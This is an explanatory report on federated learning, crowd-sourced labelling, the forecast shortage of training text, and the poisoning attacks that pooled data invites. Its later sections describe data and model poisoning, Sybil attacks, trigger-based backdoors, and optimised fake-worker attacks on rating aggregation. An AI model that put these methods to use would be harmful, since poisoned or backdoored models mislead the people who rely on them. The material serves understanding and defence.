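# Crowd-sourced data and shared training in machine learning: the data bottleneck and the poisoning attacks it invites

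## What does it mean to train a model on data pooled from many people?

In collaborative learning, many parties train one machine learning model together by contributing data, computing power or changes to the model itself. Crowd-sourced data is training data that many people outside the developer's control produce, whether as paid workers, as volunteers or without knowing it. Both exist because a model learns from examples, and for many tasks no single organisation has enough good ones. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that wants software to spot lung cancer in CT scans but has seen too few patients to train an accurate model alone. It joins with other hospitals, each of which has to keep its scans in-house.

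A contributor is any person, device or organisation whose data, ratings or computations enter the shared training. Any contributor can also do damage, and security researchers call deliberate damage at the training stage a poisoning attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

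### Parameters, loss, gradient and training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small network for reading handwritten digits may have about 200,000 parameters, while a large language model has billions. The rest of the program stays fixed during training, so everything the model learns is stored in the parameters.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. If a keyboard model gave the word "tomorrow" a low probability and the user typed "tomorrow", the loss on that example is high. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small. With $w$ for the parameters and $f_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$ out of $n$, the quantity to minimise is

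$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w)$$

The gradient, written $\nabla f(w)$, is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly.

A training step moves every parameter a short way against its gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla f(w)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient on all the data for every step would be slow, so developers usually estimate it from a small random batch and repeat the step many thousands of times.

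Pooling data is convenient because the loss is an average over examples. The gradient on the pool therefore equals the average of the gradients on its parts, weighted by their sizes. This lets training use the gradient for the whole pool even when the parts are on different machines, in different countries, and have different owners. It also gives each contributor's data a share in every training step.

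### Three ways to pool

| Form of pooling | What contributors share | Who can inspect it | Who can tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathered centrally (web text, labels, ratings) | The examples themselves | The developer, who holds every example | Whoever writes the web page, attaches the label or gives the rating |
| Federated learning | Model updates; the data stay with the contributor | Only the contributor sees the data. The server sees each update, unless encryption shows it only the total | Each contributor, through its data or its update; also the server |
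| Pooled computing power on a common dataset | Updates computed from an assigned portion of the dataset | Anyone with the dataset can, in principle, redo the computation | Each contributor, through its update; also whoever supplied the dataset |

A model update is the change to the parameters that a contributor computes and sends in. When data is gathered centrally, contributors send no updates, and the developer can read, filter and delete examples before training. But data collected from the web can be too large for anyone to read in full.

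Engineers have long pooled computing power inside data centres by splitting one dataset among many processors. Some projects now do this over the internet, and a few are permissionless, meaning that anyone may join without vetting. To check the work, an organiser can give the same portion of the data to two machines and compare the results. This check is not available in federated learning, because only one party has each portion of the data.

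Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two kinds of federated learning. "Cross-silo" training typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, while "cross-device" training uses phones and other gadgets and may include up to ten billion of them. An attacker who controls one contributor may have great influence in cross-silo training but almost none in cross-device training.

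Updates can leak information about the data behind them, so designers often deliberately limit the server's view with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts adversaries by role. Its list supports this precaution because it includes servers that can inspect every participant's update when secure aggregation is missing, and outsiders who may intercept messages on the way. But secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking individual updates for sabotage.

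Tong, Wang and Shi, in *Federated Learning in the Lens of Crowdsourcing*, call federated learning "a special form of crowdsourcing". They compare it with the older kind, in which freelancers on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk label pictures for money. Crowd workers labelled most of ImageNet, a famous collection of pictures for training image classifiers. The comparison is good up to a point, since both arrangements need to attract many participants and merge work of uneven quality.

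Crowd-sourced labelling and federated learning differ a lot in security, though. A crowd worker sends in one small answer, and a second worker will notice if a cat has been tagged as a lorry. A federated contributor sends an update as long as the model's whole list of parameters, perhaps round after round, and nobody can look through 200,000 small changes and see what they are for. Tong and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to judge whether an upload is benign because the model is a black box. Phone owners may not even notice that they are contributing, since the designers intend the training to be invisible to them.

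### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper by Google researchers, introduced the name "federated learning" and its standard procedure, in which training proceeds in rounds.

1. The server selects some contributors. Phones may be eligible only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
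2. The server sends them the current shared model, $w_t$, and a training program.
3. Each contributor $k$ runs one or more training steps on its own data and arrives at its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The contributors send their results back. (Sending the new version or only the change from $w_t$ comes to the same thing, as the server knows $w_t$.) The server may stop waiting for stragglers once enough have reported.
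5. The server combines the results into the next shared model and starts again.

The formula for combining them is the aggregation rule. In federated averaging it is a weighted mean. If all $K$ contributors take part, contributor $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and the total is $n$, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

so a contributor with a fifth of the data has a fifth of the say.

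In an invented example, three phones train a shared model with one parameter, $w$. The model guesses the score, from 0 to 10, that a user will give a certain film, and it guesses $w$ for everyone. The loss on a score $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, so the gradient on a phone's data is $w$ minus that phone's average score. The shared model starts at $w = 0$, the learning rate is 0.5, and each phone takes one step.

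| Phone | Scores held | Average score | Weight | Model after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

The server computes $0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4.5 = 2.8$. If someone had collected all 100 scores in one place, their average would have been 5.6, and one step from zero would also have given 2.8, so the server gets the same answer without seeing any of the scores. A second round brings the model to 4.2 and a third to 4.9, approaching 5.6.

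If each phone takes two steps before it reports, the phones arrive at 3, 4.5 and 6.75, and the weighted mean is 4.2. One round now makes as much progress as two rounds of one step each. The method was designed to reduce the number of rounds in this way. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, which made communication the main constraint. In their experiments, the extra computation on each phone cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

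The shortcut does no harm in the toy case only because the loss curves equally on every phone. In a neural network, several local steps can make the contributors' models diverge, and the average of two good models may be a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging them gave a poor model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging starts every contributor from the same parameters in each round, which is probably a large part of why it works. The evidence is experimental, and no theorem covers neural networks in general.

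Real runs are much larger. Avent and colleagues report that training on phones typically involves on the order of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days. They expect at least 5 per cent of the devices in a round to drop out. Most devices take part in a given training task only once, so the server can collect little evidence about which ones are trustworthy.

### Honest contributors who disagree

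Phone C's owner likes the film far more than the others do. Such differences between honest contributors' data are called heterogeneity. Statisticians would say the data are not "independent and identically distributed", or non-IID.

Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways that data can differ between contributors. People write the same words with different slants. Photographs of kangaroos come almost entirely from Australia and zoos. Parked cars are covered in snow in winter only in some regions. Two people can also label the same input differently, as when they disagree about whether a sentence sounds friendly, and a single shared model cannot suit both. Finally, some contributors hold far more data than others.

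Differences between people's data make training harder, but the bigger problem for this report is that they help attackers hide. Suppose the server receives updates of 2, 3 and 4.5 for a film. The 4.5 might come from an enthusiast or from the film's publicist, and there is no way to tell which from the number alone. If the server discards unusual updates, it will discard those from honest people with unusual tastes as well as those from attackers.

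### Ways to corrupt the pool

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data to change what the trained model does. Suppose the owner of phone C wants to lower the film's rating and replaces all 20 scores with zeros. The phone then runs the training program as intended and reports 0, and the shared model comes out at 1.9 instead of 2.8. Because scores can't go below zero, the owner can't lower the result any further in this round by changing the data.

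Model poisoning means sending a manipulated update, which need not correspond to any real data. Phone C can report $-59.5$, and the weighted mean becomes $-10$, a score that no film can get. A plain average puts no limit on what one contributor can do to it. (Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" more widely, for any direct tampering with a model's parameters, including by a supplier.)

Every data poisoning attack in federated learning changes the update a contributor sends, so model poisoning, in which a contributor can send any update, can achieve everything data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. They also note that many more contributors may be able to tamper with their data than with the software that computes the update, since typing nonsense into a phone takes no skill.

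A Byzantine contributor can send anything, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from the study of faults in distributed computing and describes a worst case, so a defence that withstands Byzantine contributors will also withstand poisoned data and broken phones. It may be stronger than necessary if the likely attackers can only mislabel some pictures.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many contributors. If the owner of phone C registers seven more phones, each claiming 20 scores, the attacker's share of the weight rises from 20 per cent to two thirds, and no individual update has to look extreme. The server has no access to the data, so it has few ways to detect that one person controls all eight phones.

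Attackers also have different goals. Some want to ruin the model in general, which Avent and colleagues call an "untargeted" attack, Vassilev and colleagues an "availability" attack, and Guo and colleagues a "compromise" attack. Others want to change one chosen behaviour and leave everything else alone, which is usually called a "targeted" attack.

The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker might add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and label them "bird". The trained model then labels green cars with the mark as birds but classifies other cars correctly. Tong and colleagues give the example of a restaurant owner who wants phone keyboards to suggest her restaurant whenever a user types "My favorite restaurant is". Some authors use "backdoor" for every kind of targeted attack,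 including those triggered by an ordinary feature of the input, such as the colour green, rather than an added mark.

Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy tends to be visible to the developer. In federated learning, according to Vassilev and colleagues, it also usually requires controlling a large percentage of the contributors. A backdoored model keeps its overall accuracy, so it can pass the usual tests, and the attacker may need to control fewer contributors.

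Poisoning has happened outside laboratories, mostly to systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day, after users taught it to misbehave. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through. And on VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware until the system misclassified that family. All three attacks came through centrally gathered data rather than federated learning.

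### Where federated learning is in use

Xu and Zhang (2025) write in *Synthetic and federated* that all production language models trained on user data in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, now use federated learning together with differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no one person's data can noticeably change the result. The Gboard models are small and do jobs such as predicting the next word. Adapting small models to the way people type has improved key measures of Google's mobile typing products by 3 to 13 per cent.

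Google also uses a related method, federated analytics, which computes statistics across many devices without training a model. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) write in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that the raw data stay on users' devices and engineers see only aggregate results. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Gboard and the Pixel Recorder app already use federated analytics, and that Android's SafetyCore service, which supports on-device warnings about unwanted content, will adopt a new version.

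In a survey from around 2020, Avent and colleagues also listed Apple's keyboard and its "Hey Siri" voice recognition, along with proposals for hospitals, drug discovery and insurance. Because of its age, the list is a poor guide to what is in use today.

Large language models still learn mostly from text and ratings that developers gather centrally, not from federated training. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that training a large model on phones strains the computing power and bandwidth of federated systems. Google instead trains small models on the phones and uses them to decide which machine-written training texts should count most when it trains the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. Phone users therefore influence that model indirectly, and a dishonest user presumably has a little influence too.

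## Why did data become the limiting factor, and is it still?

For most of the history of machine learning, the limiting factor was engineering skill. A learning program could do little with a raw photograph or email, so engineers first had to design features, which are measurements that summarise an input, such as the number of capital letters in an email or the directions of the edges in a picture. The model learned only how much weight to give each measurement. A good set of features could take years to design and seldom carried over to another task.

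Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, removed most of that work because the network learns its own features. But it needs far more examples. ImageNet, a collection of pictures that crowd workers labelled, showed that this trade-off was well worth making. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and collected pictures for each noun from image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say whether each picture showed the object. Several workers voted on each picture because any one of them might be careless. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, and the collection grew to about 14 million pictures.

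The turning point came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses at the main object in each picture. A neural network from the University of Toronto, trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, missed 15.3 per cent of the time, while the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, missed 26.2 per cent. Neural networks were decades old by then, but training this one required the labelled pictures as well as fast graphics processors.

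Roh, Heo and Whang (2018), in *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning*, call data collection "a major bottleneck" and give two reasons. Deep learning requires less feature design but may need more labelled data, and people keep applying machine learning to new tasks that have no labelled data yet. In their example, a data scientist at a gear factory wants a model to spot scratches and dents. Machine translation can draw on decades of examples, but each new product or defect at the factory starts with few pictures or none. Labelling pictures by hand is expensive and takes someone who knows what a bad gear looks like.

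That argument is mainly about labels, and it doesn't apply directly to large language models. A model that learns to predict the next word needs no labeller, since the next word in the text is the right answer. This made the whole web usable as training data, and the worry shifted from getting enough labels to getting enough text.

### How much text a model can use

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.8 English words. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ arithmetic operations, or about six per parameter per token. With a fixed compute budget $C$, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text.

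An influential analysis from 2020 favoured large models. With ten times the computing power, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to check this, and one of their methods was to fit the final loss with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

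Here $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for having too little text. For a fixed budget the loss is lowest where $\alpha A / N^{\alpha} = \beta B / D^{\beta}$. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal the condition reduces to

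$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that an exponent of about 0.35, with $B$ about 2.85 times $A$, gives the usual figure of 20. Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal. Doubling the model then means doubling the text, at four times the cost.

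Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam-style test against Gopher's 60.0. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that two large runs are not many. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other researchers have since confirmed that text and parameters should grow at about the same rate. One group found that better text lowers the ideal ratio of text to parameters, so twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb.

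| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

The last row comes from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which explains why a developer would go so far past 20. A small model is cheaper to run, so if many people will use it, spending more on training may save the developer money overall. Researchers call this overtraining, and it uses up text faster than following the compute-optimal rule would.

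### The forecast that public text would run out

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), which they revised in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens, and simulating the uncertainties gives a median of 510 trillion. They judge that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on, but then adjust the total upwards because a model can usefully read the same text several times.

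At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model of

$$N = \frac{300 \times 10^{12}}{20} = 15 \times 10^{12}$$

or 15 trillion parameters, and the cost of training it is

$$C = 6 \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \times (300 \times 10^{12}) = 2.7 \times 10^{28}$$

operations. Epoch AI itself gives $5 \times 10^{28}$, because its projections of supply and demand cross at about 400 trillion tokens, and the cost grows with the square of the amount of text. GPT-4, released in 2023, took around $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations by the estimate that Villalobos and colleagues use. The run worked out here would be over 500 times larger.

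Villalobos and colleagues estimated when the shortage would arrive by extrapolating the growth of training sets, which had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Their median estimate for when the stock will be used up is 2028, and Epoch AI puts the probability of it happening between 2026 and 2032 at 80 per cent. Overtraining would bring the date forward, to 2027 if developers overtrain by a factor of five and to 2025 if they do so by a factor of a hundred.

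The forecast period has begun, but the forecast is hard to check directly because the leading laboratories do not publish the sizes of their training sets. One of the few public figures comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. That is 2.4 times the 15 trillion that Meta reported for Llama 3 a year earlier, which fits the trend. But earlier models generated some of the Qwen3 text, so the figure overstates the use of human writing.

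Epoch AI's forecasts deserve caution because its 2022 prediction that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was wrong. It had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half of them from books, papers and other curated collections. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated text, which multiplied the estimate by five, and that repeating text did little harm, which multiplied it again by two to five. Developers had learned to use more of a web that had hardly changed, and they may do so again. Epoch AI itself expected them to find ways round the shortage as text became scarcer relative to computing power, and never predicted that progress would stop.

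### Five shortages

People who talk about "running out of data" may have any of five things in mind, and the remedies differ.

Epoch AI's forecast is about raw text, and the supply of it barely grows. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computing power that developers use for pretraining (the initial training on raw text) quadruples. Hiring writers would hardly help, since Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing full-time for a year would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and private messages might hold two quadrillion tokens, but using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate its writers' privacy.

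Labels are still scarce because, as Roh and colleagues explained, a new task has none. Language models need them too. After pretraining, developers typically pay people to write example answers and judge which of two responses is better. This data is tiny compared with the web, but every item takes a person's time.

As models surpassed the average crowd worker, a separate market developed for specialist knowledge. A non-chemist cannot tell which of two chemistry answers is right, so firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write problems and grade answers. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI. Mercor said later that year that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day. Money can relieve the shortage of specialist data, but only as far as there are experts willing to do the work.

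Legal access to web text can shrink even as the web grows. Most sites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated crawlers should leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, reported that in a single year such restrictions had closed off about 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28 per cent of those from its best-maintained sources. Some owners sell access instead. In 2024 Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Lawsuits have also made it more expensive to take text without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that respects the restrictions loses well-edited sites first, so presumably a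 larger share of the remaining text comes from authors nobody has vetted.

Data from trustworthy sources can be very scarce even when text is plentiful, and this is the shortage that matters most for poisoning. The usual filters look for text that resembles good writing or improves test scores, but they don't show who wrote a page or why. As the amount of machine-written text on the web grows, authorship becomes even harder to establish.

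### Stretching the existing text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text repeatedly. Kim and colleagues tested the limits of this approach using only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing power. A model with 300 million parameters improved at first, but with too many repetitions it began to overfit, meaning that it memorised its training text and got worse at predicting new text. Larger models did not solve the problem, since with the standard methods a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million.

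They then penalised large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual, which discourages memorising, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that this combination reaches the same loss as the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. The gain held at the larger sizes they tried, but 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the stock Epoch AI estimated, so applying the figure to the largest models requires a long extrapolation.

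Repetition also works better when the scarce text is mixed with plenty of other text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a small specialised collection can then tolerate 15 to 20 repetitions, whereas the older rule of thumb for a single source was fewer than four. Accepting somewhat worse text worked better than repeating a narrow selection of the best.

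*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests removing the filter altogether. One well-known filtering procedure keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, but a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion. In experiments on a small sample of the archive, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the whole sample than on any of five filtered versions. Even adding web pages with their words in random order improved the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

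This needs a great deal of computing power. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on their full archive of 240 trillion tokens may overtake training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations, 37 times the run worked out above. Until then, developers have good reason to filter. The result also concerns accidental rubbish rather than deliberate attacks. Mohri and colleagues note that someone could construct harmful data, such as false statements that look exactly like good text, and they did not find much of it in the archive. A model that can ignore random noise may still learn from text that an attacker has designed to influence it.

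### Synthetic data and checkable answers

Models can also generate training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues say the evidence on training with such synthetic data is mixed. If each model learns from the output of the one before, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human writing reduces the damage.

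Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything, and they credit model research with making huge training runs possible. But if progress depends on more text and synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute, the main source of progress will stall. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect that, and they did not test it.

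Models can also learn without more text through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of software, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One problem can yield thousands of attempts, so the amount of training depends far more on computing power than on the stock of human writing. The gains have been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text. On a general scale of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

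The method suits subjects where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to essays or medical advice, where developers still depend on people's judgement or on models trained to imitate it.

### What the loss curves show

If the supply of text had become a hard limit, pretraining should have stopped improving. Evidence on this came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record of how well its models predict unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI rests mostly on "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor) on a very large corpus of data".

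The measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for the pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent in the first model to 47 per cent in the second.

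In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed data on 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

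So pretraining has not stopped yielding gains, but it is less clear what the curves imply about data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Those years alone might have suggested a shortage of text. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI tried for two years to train larger models and failed, then solved its technical problems and applied two years of research at once. If gw is right, the flat stretch reflects engineering trouble and the steep one reflects catching up, so neither is evidence about the supply of text.

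The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The test set is small, as OpenAI concedes, and consists of OpenAI's own code. Code is easier to generate and check automatically than almost any other kind of text, so a model could improve quickly at predicting code while good prose remained scarce.

Computing power may well be the tighter limit on pretraining for now. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year from GPT-4 onward, they will reach $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ operations in late 2027. Until then, a developer who trains compute-optimally will run short of chips before text, though one who overtrains heavily may not. The laboratories' spending also supports this view. Epoch AI observed in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck.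 Spending on data has risen, as the market for experts shows, but chips still dominate the laboratories' budgets.

Whether data is the limiting factor therefore depends on the kind of data. Raw text is probably not the limit today, though it may become so within a few years. Specialist knowledge and text of known origin are much more likely to be limiting, since extra computing power does little to supply them.

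### Who still supplies the data

Repeating text gives its existing contributors more influence without adding new ones. If a poisoned page gets past the filter, the model trains on it as many times as on the other pages. Looser filters let in text from more strangers. The methods of Kim and colleagues could have the opposite effect, because a developer who needs only a fifth of the text can be more selective about who wrote it, though even that fifth may be too much for anyone to vouch for.

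Synthetic text still depends on outside authors, because the model that generates it was trained on their writing and developers often give it web pages to rewrite. False claims and planted associations in those sources can carry over into the synthetic text. When another company's model generates the text, that company also becomes a contributor.

Developers depend least on outside contributors for tasks whose answers a program can check. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, trained entirely on synthetic examples. Language models still depend on outsiders because they begin reinforcement learning with whatever they learned from the web. Developers also need problems and programs that check the answers, and they get many of these from contractors and public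 code collections. A contributor who writes a faulty checker can teach a model to give wrong answers without changing its training text.

Computing power involves no outside data. A company with its own data centres doesn't have to trust anyone else to supply its computing power, but groups that pool computers over the internet have to trust outsiders.

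## How can the people who label and rate data corrupt it?

A crowd worker can corrupt a label just by giving the wrong answer, so people who buy labels rarely trust a single worker. The usual precaution, as with ImageNet, is redundant labelling: several workers answer the same question and the majority wins. Suppose three workers answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

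$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If one of the three workers always lies, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64$ per cent of the time. The buyer would have done better with one honest worker, who is right 80 per cent of the time. Hiring more workers costs more but improves accuracy. Five honest workers reach 94.2 per cent, and four honest workers with one liar still reach 81.9 per cent.

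Buyers also mix in test questions whose answers they already know and dismiss workers who get too many wrong. This catches workers who click at random or lie all the time, but not those who lie only occasionally and choose when.

### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to judge workers without any known answers. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may assess the same patient differently. Their method estimates the true labels and the workers' error rates together:

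1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at each true label.
2. From those guesses, estimate how often each worker $u$ answers $k$ when the truth is $j$. Call this rate $\theta^u_{jk}$.
3. Use the rates to recompute how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If $\pi_j$ is the overall frequency of label $j$, and $x_i^u$ is worker $u$'s answer on item $i$, the formula in step 3 is

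$$P(\text{truth}_i = j) \propto \pi_j \prod_u \theta^u_{j,\,x_i^u}$$

For yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common and each worker is equally accurate on both, this amounts to a weighted vote. A worker with accuracy $p$ has weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.39 at 80 per cent accuracy, zero for someone who guesses at random, and negative for someone who is usually wrong.

The three workers above show how answers alone can expose a liar. The two honest workers agree with each other 68 per cent of the time (both right 64 per cent, both wrong 4 per cent), and each agrees with the liar only 20 per cent of the time. Write $a_{ij}$ for the agreement rate of workers $i$ and $j$, and $c_i = 2p_i - 1$. If their errors are independent, $2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$, so

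$$c_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1} = \frac{0.36 \times (-0.6)}{-0.6} = 0.36$$

Worker 1 is therefore right either 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent of the time. The data fit two honest workers and a liar exactly as well as one truthful worker and two who are usually wrong, so the buyer has to choose between these explanations by assuming that most workers do better than chance. Under that assumption, the liar's accuracy is zero. Reversing the liar's answers gives the right label every time, which makes the liar the most useful of the three workers once the buyer has enough answers to detect the lying.

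A sensible attacker would tell the truth on 95 of every 100 items and lie about the five that matter. The attacker would then appear 95 per cent accurate and get a weight of 2.94, more than the two honest workers' combined 2.77, which is enough to outvote them on every item the attacker lies about. The attacker would probably beat them on the test questions too. The tie-breaking assumption also allows a Sybil attack. If one person runs two of the three accounts and lies on both, the method will classify the honest worker as the liar.

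### Attackers who earn a good reputation

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, had a computer work out the best way to exploit earned trust in systems that combine numerical ratings. One of their targets was a widely used method called CRH, which alternates between two steps much as Dawid and Skene's does. It takes a weighted average of the ratings as the consensus for each item, and then resets each worker's weight to

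$$w_u = \log \frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_u}$$

where $D_u$ is the total squared distance between worker $u$'s ratings and the consensus. Anyone who stays close to the consensus gains weight.

The simulated attacker adds fake workers to move the consensus on chosen items as far as possible. Every fake rating has to fall within the range of the real workers' ratings, so that none stands out. The attacker's program runs CRH to see what weights the fake workers get, adjusts their ratings to do more damage, and repeats. On items where there was little to gain, the program had the fake workers rate like everyone else, which raised their weight on the remaining items. When a fifth of the workers were fake, they ended up with higher weights than the real workers.

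In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten workers to a text. Fang and colleagues attacked 60 of the texts. With 10 per cent fake workers, or four people, the average error on those texts rose to 93.69. That error is a squared distance, so the typical shift was about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale, which is noticeable but moderate. The attack needed only one fake rating per text, beside ten real ones. In a plain average, that rating would have to be 107 points away from the others to move the result as far. Fake workers who rated at random did little damage.

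The strongest version of the attack assumes that the attacker can see every honest worker's ratings. Fang and colleagues point out that this is realistic for weather reports, which are often public, but less so for a labelling platform where workers can't see one another's answers. When the attacker could see only some of the ratings, the attack was weaker but still usually beat the simpler ones.

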